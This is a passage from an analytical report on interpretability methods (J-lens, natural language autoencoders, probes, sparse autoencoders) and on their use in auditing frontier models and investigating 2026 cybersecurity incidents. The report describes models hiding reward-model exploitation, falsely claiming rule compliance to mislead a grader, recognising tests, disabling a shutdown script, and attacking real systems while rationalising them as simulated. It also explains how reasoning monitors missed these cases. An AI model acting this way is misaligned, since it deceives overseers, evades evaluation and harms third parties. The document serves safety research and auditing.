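lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J(ℓ)·h))

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, U is the model's scoring matrix, and norm is the rescaling the model applies before U. Each entry of J(ℓ) measures how much one number in the final stream changes, on average, when one number at layer ℓ changes slightly. The average is over about 1,000 ordinary prompts, and over the current token and all later ones. Averaging removes effects that are specific to one context, leaving the words the model is generally ready to use. Replacing J(ℓ) with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

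To fit the lens, the program runs one backward pass per prompt for each number in the final stream. Each pass covers every layer, so all the matrices come from the same run. For Kimi K2, with 7,168 numbers in the stream, 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens and 64 billion operations per token for a backward pass, the total is

7,168 × 128,000 × 64 billion ≈ 5.9 × 10¹⁹ operations

The computation takes about 33 H100-hours at 50% of peak speed, or about four hours on one eight-chip server. Prompts ten times as long, or software ten times slower, would raise this to about 330 H100-hours, or about 20 minutes on a thousand chips. The matrices for all 61 layers take up about 6 gigabytes.

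The words the lens finds account for at most about 10% of the variance in a model's activations, mostly in the middle layers. That part seems important, though. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed it, the model could still parse text and write fluently but lost the ability to do complex reasoning silently. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* agrees that the lens finds something significant but warns against reading too much into explanations researchers came up with after seeing the results.

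*J-Space*, an explainer from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, describes an experiment in which an intervention disrupted a model's ability to report and reason flexibly about Spanish, but not its automatic processing of the language. The same fact seems to reach the output by two routes, and the lens covers only one of them. The lens may therefore reveal little of a suspect model's bad behaviour if that behaviour is more like a habit than a plan.

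The readouts are also noisy, because some tokens contribute very noisy gradients to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, introduced a successor called the J++ lens, which groups the activations at each layer into clusters and fits a matrix to each cluster. It then combines these matrices using learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the clusters that give poor readouts. It also adopts the R-lens, another group's change to the backward pass that makes readouts from early layers more faithful. The J++ lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either predecessor, and once fitted it still needs only one matrix per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe the work as preliminary.

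### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a paragraph of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation. The second, the reconstructor, stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimizes

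loss = ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the explanation and R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that give a smaller error. An explanation has room for about 500 tokens, and the activations come from longer texts, so the verbalizer can't simply copy out everything the model has read.

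This loss doesn't require the explanation to be readable or true. Without preparation, some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. The team therefore first asks Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage, and trains both copies on the summaries it writes. This gives the explanations a readable style from the start, but may also build in Claude's assumptions about how models think. After this preparation, the NLA typically explains 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60–80%.

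To check whether the explanations contained hidden codes, the team paraphrased them, translated them into French and shuffled their parts. The reconstructor did only slightly worse on the altered versions, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. Editing an explanation can also change the model's behaviour. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot, for which it would normally use the rhyme "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often wrote "mouse" or "house", though the intervention succeeded only about half the time.

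A harder test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. AI agents had to find the root cause of the model's behavior. Agents with an NLA could do so without seeing any of the model's training data. SAEs trained on the same generic text as the NLA did not reliably help, because they had features for individual quirks but not for the idea that linked them. The NLA had an advantage because it began as a copy of the misaligned model and inherited its knowledge. A developer investigating its own model would have the same advantage.

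The output of an NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint included the underlying cause, while the output of one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through included only the individual quirks. A developer that doesn't know which layer represents a concept most strongly would have to train NLAs on several layers.

For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, or 576 H100-hours, and raised the variance explained from 38% to 71%. If the work scales with active parameters, Kimi K2 would need about 680 H100-hours per layer. The two copies would need about 250 H100s to fit in memory, assuming six bytes per parameter and the use of half of each chip's memory. On that many chips, the arithmetic alone would take under three hours, but a run of this kind rarely gets near 50% of peak speed, and Opus 4.6 explained less variance throughout training than the smaller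 Claude models did. A few days per layer, including the summaries and preparation, seems a more realistic guess. Variance explained grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so raising it much further would take far longer.

A laboratory may be able to skip much of this, because NLAs trained on early versions of a Claude model also seem to work on later versions, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not study this transfer carefully. Anthropic has already used NLAs to check new models before release.

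Using an NLA is slow as well. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript produces about 5 million tokens of text, which would take one person roughly 250 hours to read. The team considers it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full. It sampled 50 tokens per transcript when it looked for signs that a model suspected it was being tested. On one evaluation, the sample missed suspicions that the model had stated openly elsewhere in its answer.

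The explanations also contain false statements, which the team calls confabulations. For a passage about Korean history, the NLA generated the false claim that the text mentioned a certain historical source. The general theme of an explanation is more often right than its details, and a claim that recurs across neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Training did not reduce the rate of false claims.

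Researchers can check claims about the input by reading it, but they can't check claims about the model's intentions this way. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could infer a plausible motive that the activation doesn't contain. It might also fail to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a specific input sets off). The team therefore uses NLAs to suggest explanations, then tests them with other methods.

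A related tool, the activation oracle, answers specific questions about an activation. It takes less compute to train, but small changes in the wording of a question moved its scores by up to 10 percentage points. When asked about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently gave an unrelated explanation about making brand names memorable. An oracle's errors are harder to spot than an NLA's because it can build a false answer around the question.

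### Preparation times compared

The estimates below are for Kimi K2 at 50% of peak speed, except where they use Goodfire's measured harvesting speed. They leave out the time to write software.

| Tool | Preparation time | H100-hours | Coverage | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Minutes to fit, hours or days to collect examples | About 2 | One question at one layer | Learns a correlated cue; misses anything nobody asked about |
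| Neurons | 16 hours on 1,000 chips to label them all | 16,000 | MLPs in every layer, not attention | Meaning spread over many neurons; weak on rare phrases and early layers |
| J-lens | Four hours on 8 chips | 33–330 | Words the model is ready to use, at every layer | Noisy; reads at most about 10% of the variance |
| NLA | A few days | 680 or more | One layer, 60–80% of the variance | False details; claims about motives hard to check |
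| SAE, 16 million features | 1.5–20 days on 64 chips | 2,300–31,000 | One layer | Missing, split and unstable features |
| CLT, 30 million features | 15 days on 1,000 chips | 361,000 | MLPs in every layer, with links between them | Error nodes; frozen attention |

The first four rows add up to less than a twentieth of the compute for the CLT, and most of that is for labeling neurons. A developer could run all of them while the CLT trains. Results from one tool can also guide the use of another. Shone and Dunlap used J-lens readouts to pick out neurons, and a developer could train a probe to check for a motive that an NLA suggests.

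## Investigations already carried out on frontier models

A tool that is ready in time is useful only if the people using it find the problem. Anthropic has published much of the evidence on whether they do. It comes from a game in which researchers hid a flaw in a model, from audits of new models before release, and from investigations of models that had attacked real computer systems.

### A planted objective

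In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams of researchers to find it, as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes. The objective was to exploit the mistakes of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later tested NLAs on the same model, it first trained on documents about an invented Oxford paper that listed 52 biases reward models supposedly share. These included scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate and scoring answers lower when they tell people to see a doctor. The model then learned to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

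The teams had a few days, and three of the four found the objective. The team that failed could only query the model, without access to its internals or training data. The successful teams used SAEs, but they also searched the training data and tried to get the model to reveal the objective, so their success doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed.

In later experiments, AI agents played the auditors. Agents with an SAE could find the objective if the SAE had been trained on the same text as the model, including the documents about the invented paper, but failed if those documents were left out of the SAE's training text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that SAEs in this game work mostly as a complicated way of searching the training data for something incriminating. A developer can search its own training data directly.

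However, agents that could search only the text from the first training stage did better than agents that could also search the later stages. Agents with access to every stage seemed to assume that misalignment comes from the later ones, so they spent their effort there. Agents with only the first-stage text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and for them NLAs were nearly a distraction.

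Even where NLAs helped agents find the root cause, they did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found.

The game was easier than a real investigation. The auditors had good reason to think there was something to find, and in the experiments with agents, the SAE and the NLA were ready before timing began. The model was also much smaller than a frontier model, so questioning it and examining its internals takes less compute.

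### Audits before release

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language, a behaviour that nobody had planted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran NLAs over five transcripts of this. In all five, the explanations mentioned the language of the answer well before the model wrote any of it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

In the Russian case, the user's mention of vodka did not seem to be the trigger. Russian appeared in the explanations before the word "vodka" did, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The reply seemed to come from a persistent assumption that the user was not really an English speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired an English translation of a foreign prompt with a reply left in the original language, and they found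 such examples when they searched the training data.

This is probably the best published case for looking inside a model during an audit. The transcripts showed that the language had changed, but nothing in them pointed to badly translated training data. The internal evidence suggested where to look, and the researchers could then check the answer without relying on the NLA.

The researchers also investigated whether Opus 4.6 was lying about its tools, because it sometimes ignored a tool's result and reported its own answer without mentioning the difference. In one test, they rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491. The NLA explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch rather than planned to hide it. An attribution graph supported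 this by showing that the model had worked out a number ending in 91 while reading the question and attended more strongly to that than to the tool's result. To build that graph, Anthropic must have had at least one working dictionary for Opus 4.6 by May 2026, when the paper came out.

The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, found more troubling behavior. The model used a macro on a training task that forbade macros, and added a variable to its script stating that it had not used any. Its written output contained no reasoning about this. The NLA explanations described the variable as a way to mislead a presumed grader. A transcript would show the false statement, but the explanations provide evidence of its purpose.

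The same team also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. A model may behave better when it thinks it is being watched, which makes safety test results look better than they should. NLAs flagged suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never expressed suspicion in writing. NLAs also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, but both were conversations about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use these rates only to compare one test with another, because a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks it is 20% likely to be in a test.

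*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, a suspiciously large improvement. The model had become better at recognizing tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Finding such a direction takes far less work than training a dictionary. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers found one by comparing the activations on a prompt telling the model it was being tested with those on a matched prompt that did not.

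Audits are likely to depend more on methods like these. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The published accounts of these audits focus on findings rather than hours or staff, so they don't show how much of a release schedule the work takes up. They do show that auditors start with existing tools. Auditors can only use an NLA to read activations from situations they thought to create, and faster tools wouldn't remove that limit. Anthropic also audited Claude Mythos 5 before release, and learned afterwards what its tests had left out.

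### The 2026 security incidents

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during security exercises. The exercises were supposed to run without internet access, but an error left the connection open. The company first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had often written that the internet they reached was simulated.

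Anthropic withdrew that judgement 41 days later in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It said it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them.

The most serious incident involved Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository while describing the internet as a simulation. Investigators used several methods, including NLAs and the template lens (T-lens), to find out whether the model really believed this. The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes just before a given word.

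| Method | What the investigators measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the written reasoning | Share of actions where Mythos 5 clearly treated new evidence as real | 1% |
| Showing the evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, one piece at a time | Share of the evidence they judged likely to be real | 79% |
| Interrupting the task with a question | Answers admitting possible harm, normally and when told the answer was private | 13% and 27% |
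| Adding signs that the internet was real, at the point of deciding | Reasoning that mentions the target may be real, before and after | 11% and 88% |
| The same edit | Runs that went ahead with actions outside the exercise, before and after | about 45% both times |
| T-lens | Tokens with signs of doubt while the model called the internet simulated, and in a matched control | 11.6% and 8.2% |
| NLA | Actions that referred to a simulation while the explanation indicated something real | 44 of 234 (19%) |

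The first five rows need no access to activations, and they already undermine the model's account. Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence in isolation but mostly explained it away in the middle of a task. Making the danger more obvious changed what it wrote much more than what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and in 22% of those runs it then looked for a simulated way to upload it.

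The last two rows use activations recorded during the incident, which might show what Mythos 5 was representing at the time. The other rows can't show this. A fresh copy that judges the evidence correctly shows only what the model was able to conclude. But the evidence from the recorded activations is thin, because the T-lens difference is 3.4 percentage points and the 19% has no matched control.

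Some of that 19% might also have appeared if Mythos 5 had no doubts. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it explains, and fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged most of this evidence to be real. If an activation carried a description of a payment page, the verbalizer might have added its own inference that the page was real. The investigators could have tested for this by running the NLA on a simulated exercise that looked just as convincing.

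Anthropic also ran NLAs on the answers Mythos 5 gave when investigators interrupted it. In 103 of 2,430 answers that described the model's actions as harmless, the explanations repeatedly indicated that it was rationalizing, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that this could be innocent, because the model was writing an argument that the internet was simulated, and an accurate description of that text would sound much the same.

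The second incident involved an unreleased research model that Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5. The model tested whether its internet was real, wrongly concluded that the internet was a replica, attacked other organizations' systems, and stopped when it recognized a real company. When investigators asked whether it would continue if it knew its target was real, it indicated in 225 of 300 answers that it would not. It then continued in 210 of those 225 cases, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. The NLA gave a stable sign of rationalization in 10 of those 210 cases.

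Investigators found no such sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. That comparison may be weak evidence. If it covered only the other 15 of the 225 answers, a rate of 10 in 210 would produce no signs about half the time, since (1 − 10/210)¹⁵ ≈ 0.48.

Internal evidence mattered least in the third incident, where investigators answered the main question about Claude Opus 4.7 by replaying its transcript, without examining its activations. The model had written openly that its target was a real website, but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack the site. When investigators added a notice to the site saying that access was not permitted, the share of runs that engaged with the site fell from 69% to 23%. An explicit prohibition from the user reduced it to zero.

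Anthropic says that it trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, and is less certain about edited replays and interpretability results. However, the written reasoning misled the company in July. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read the model's reasoning after the fact, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A monitor that reads activations might be less prone to this error, but the results above don't yet show that it would be reliable.

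The investigators also failed to find a single root cause. They found some similarly biased reasoning in the training data, but it did not become more common as training went on. Adding more alignment training reduced it. The cause of the bias in Mythos 5 apparently left no clear trace in the data, unlike the badly translated examples that caused the language switching.

Anthropic's pre-release audit had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tested a security exercise that showed signs of being both simulated and real and that had no intended solution within its limits.

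### How long the investigations took

The assessment appeared 41 days after the first disclosure, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows that the analysis was still under way after 32 days. The work after disclosure therefore took at most 41 days, but the dates don't show how many people worked on the assessment or how much of that time went on interpretability. Some of it went on finding more cases. In August, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, that its first search of 141,000 transcripts had missed. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A quick filter picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed them all without finding any further cases as serious. By September, Anthropic had not investigated the fourth incident in the same depth as the others.

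The company also signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation of all four incidents. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and allows an extension.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported a separate incident on 4 August. Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions affecting real people in 9 of 43 runs of a security test. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in the test. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) 80 days later, on 23 October. It examines the transcript of one of the nine runs in depth and then the other eight.

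AISI published its own investigation the same day. It had already reported the security failures and wanted to know how alignment failures had contributed to the incident (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026). Its researchers rebuilt the test as a simulation and questioned the model (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case.

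These conclusions closely match Anthropic's about its own incidents, and AISI reached them by studying what the model did and wrote. An outside team with no interpretability tools could therefore have established the most important facts about Mythos 5. Evidence from a model's internals would matter more if the model could keep its story consistent under questioning, which Mythos 5 could not do.

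Both of Anthropic's assessments took longer than the pause of a few weeks considered here, even though the company had already published its NLA method and used it in audits. A company that had paused all other work could presumably go faster. But these investigations started from transcripts in which the harm was obvious, and a developer with a vaguer suspicion would first have to find out what to investigate.

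### Why the laboratories changed course

The two laboratories that have done most to build dictionaries for large models have moved away from trying to explain a whole model. Nanda and colleagues announced the change at Google DeepMind on 1 December 2025. Their team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping for a readable representation of any activation. It measured progress by how well an SAE rebuilt activations with few active features. They now think this measure was a mistake, because better scores didn't show what an SAE could be used for or how much error would be acceptable.

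The team learned more by trying SAEs on tasks with a clear result. Contrary to one prediction, a classifier built from a few readable features mostly did not work better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar kinds of text. SAEs also did poorly at removing specific knowledge from a model and did not beat simple steering vectors at suppressing a model's suspicion that it was being tested. The team decided to lower the priority of SAE research, though it still rates SAEs highly for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model has information about a person.

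The team now chooses "proxy tasks", measurable tasks that stand in for a goal too distant to test directly. One of its examples is the auditing game, where success is evidence that researchers can find a goal a model is hiding. The team tries the simplest method first and aims to know within two weeks whether a new direction is working.

In a small investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems under instructions that said the computer would shut down if it asked for the next problem. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, which looked like resistance to human control. The researchers thought interpretability tools would take too much effort on a model of that size, so they read its written reasoning instead. The model seemed confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When they changed the prompt to state that shutdown came first, it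 always complied. A developer that began a pause by training dictionaries might take weeks to reach the same conclusion.

Nanda had already given up on the field's most ambitious goal. In his introduction to an interview with Nanda on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Robert Wiblin writes that Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

Anthropic announced its own change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the interpretability team used to focus on a long-term programme of breaking models down into understandable parts and describing how they interact. Over the previous year, it shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalize.

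Google DeepMind's researchers changed approach mainly because dictionaries had disappointed them. Lindsey's reasons have more to do with demand for interpretability, as models are doing more of their reasoning silently and Anthropic has had real incidents to explain. Investigating these incidents often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which he considers a natural question for interpretability. Investigators asked that question in the September assessment, but they considered the answer only weakly suggestive.

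If laboratories stop building a complete set of dictionaries for each new model, they won't have one when a pause begins. They are more likely to have NLAs, steering vectors and probes, and people who have recently used them on real incidents.

### The case for continuing

Supporters of the full programme think the laboratories may be giving up just as the work gets easier. If Cammarata is right about neurons, researchers could return to what he regards as ordinary science, tracing how the neurons connect and having AI agents run huge numbers of experiments to test each explanation. He thinks the outlook is "far better than I'd feared". On this view, poor results from SAEs are evidence against SAEs but not against the larger goal.

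A second argument concerns trust. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post criticizing Google DeepMind's change of direction, warns that a verbalizer can invent the thoughts a monitor is trying to catch. Researchers who understand the mechanism can tell invented thoughts from real ones, but those who only track a task score may not notice when the tool's output no longer matches the model. The post argues that the field should commit either to understanding how the model works or to improving the metric. The incident assessment gives this argument some support, because its investigators could not tell whether the suspicious or the innocent reading of an explanation was right.

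A third argument, made in replies to Nanda and colleagues' post, is that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use, and that nobody could have asked Newton to forecast what mechanics would be good for. Nanda and colleagues accept that this might be right, and say that their own team disagrees about it. They want some of the field to keep doing open-ended work, but they expect researchers to do too much of it because they find it the most appealing. They therefore argue that the next researcher should probably choose a practical problem.

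For a developer in a pause, the strongest consideration is that finding a problem is different from ruling one out. Targeted tools can answer a specific question, such as whether the model thought it was in a simulation, but they can't show that there are no problems nobody has asked about. A complete account of the model could, at least in principle, which is why people wanted one. But a method that explains only most of a model has the same weakness as a targeted one, because the unexplained part could contain the problem. The full programme therefore offers this kind of assurance only if it comes close to finishing, and the disagreement is largely about whether it can.

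### The forecast for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the company a goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He wanted a check-up, similar to a brain scan, with a high probability of revealing a model's tendency to lie, seek power or fall for jailbreaks. He bet strongly that the field as a whole would succeed within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. His main worry was that powerful AI might arrive sooner. He also cited the auditing game as a sign of progress, noting that some of the successful teams had made good use of interpretability.

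Parts of this have held up well. The NLAs and the J-lens described earlier didn't exist when he wrote, and Anthropic now routinely uses interpretability in audits and investigations. AI agents do much of the labelling and testing that once limited the field, so progress could be faster in 2027 than in 2026.

Reliable detection still looks unlikely in 2027. Mythos 5 was a fair test because Anthropic had its newest tools, and its audit still gave no warning of the behaviour that followed. Investigators found hints with the same family of tools once they knew exactly which transcripts to examine, but reliable detection would have to work before anyone knew where to look. Lindsey's horizon of 6 to 18 months runs from mid-2027 to mid-2028, but it covers monitoring for hidden misalignment and explaining past behaviour, which are narrower aims than a check-up that finds most problems.

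Another auditing game could test the forecast directly. Researchers would plant flaws in some copies of a frontier model and leave others unchanged, without telling the auditors which were which. The share of planted flaws the auditors missed, and the number of unchanged copies they wrongly flagged, would give a developer a much better idea of how much to trust a clean result.
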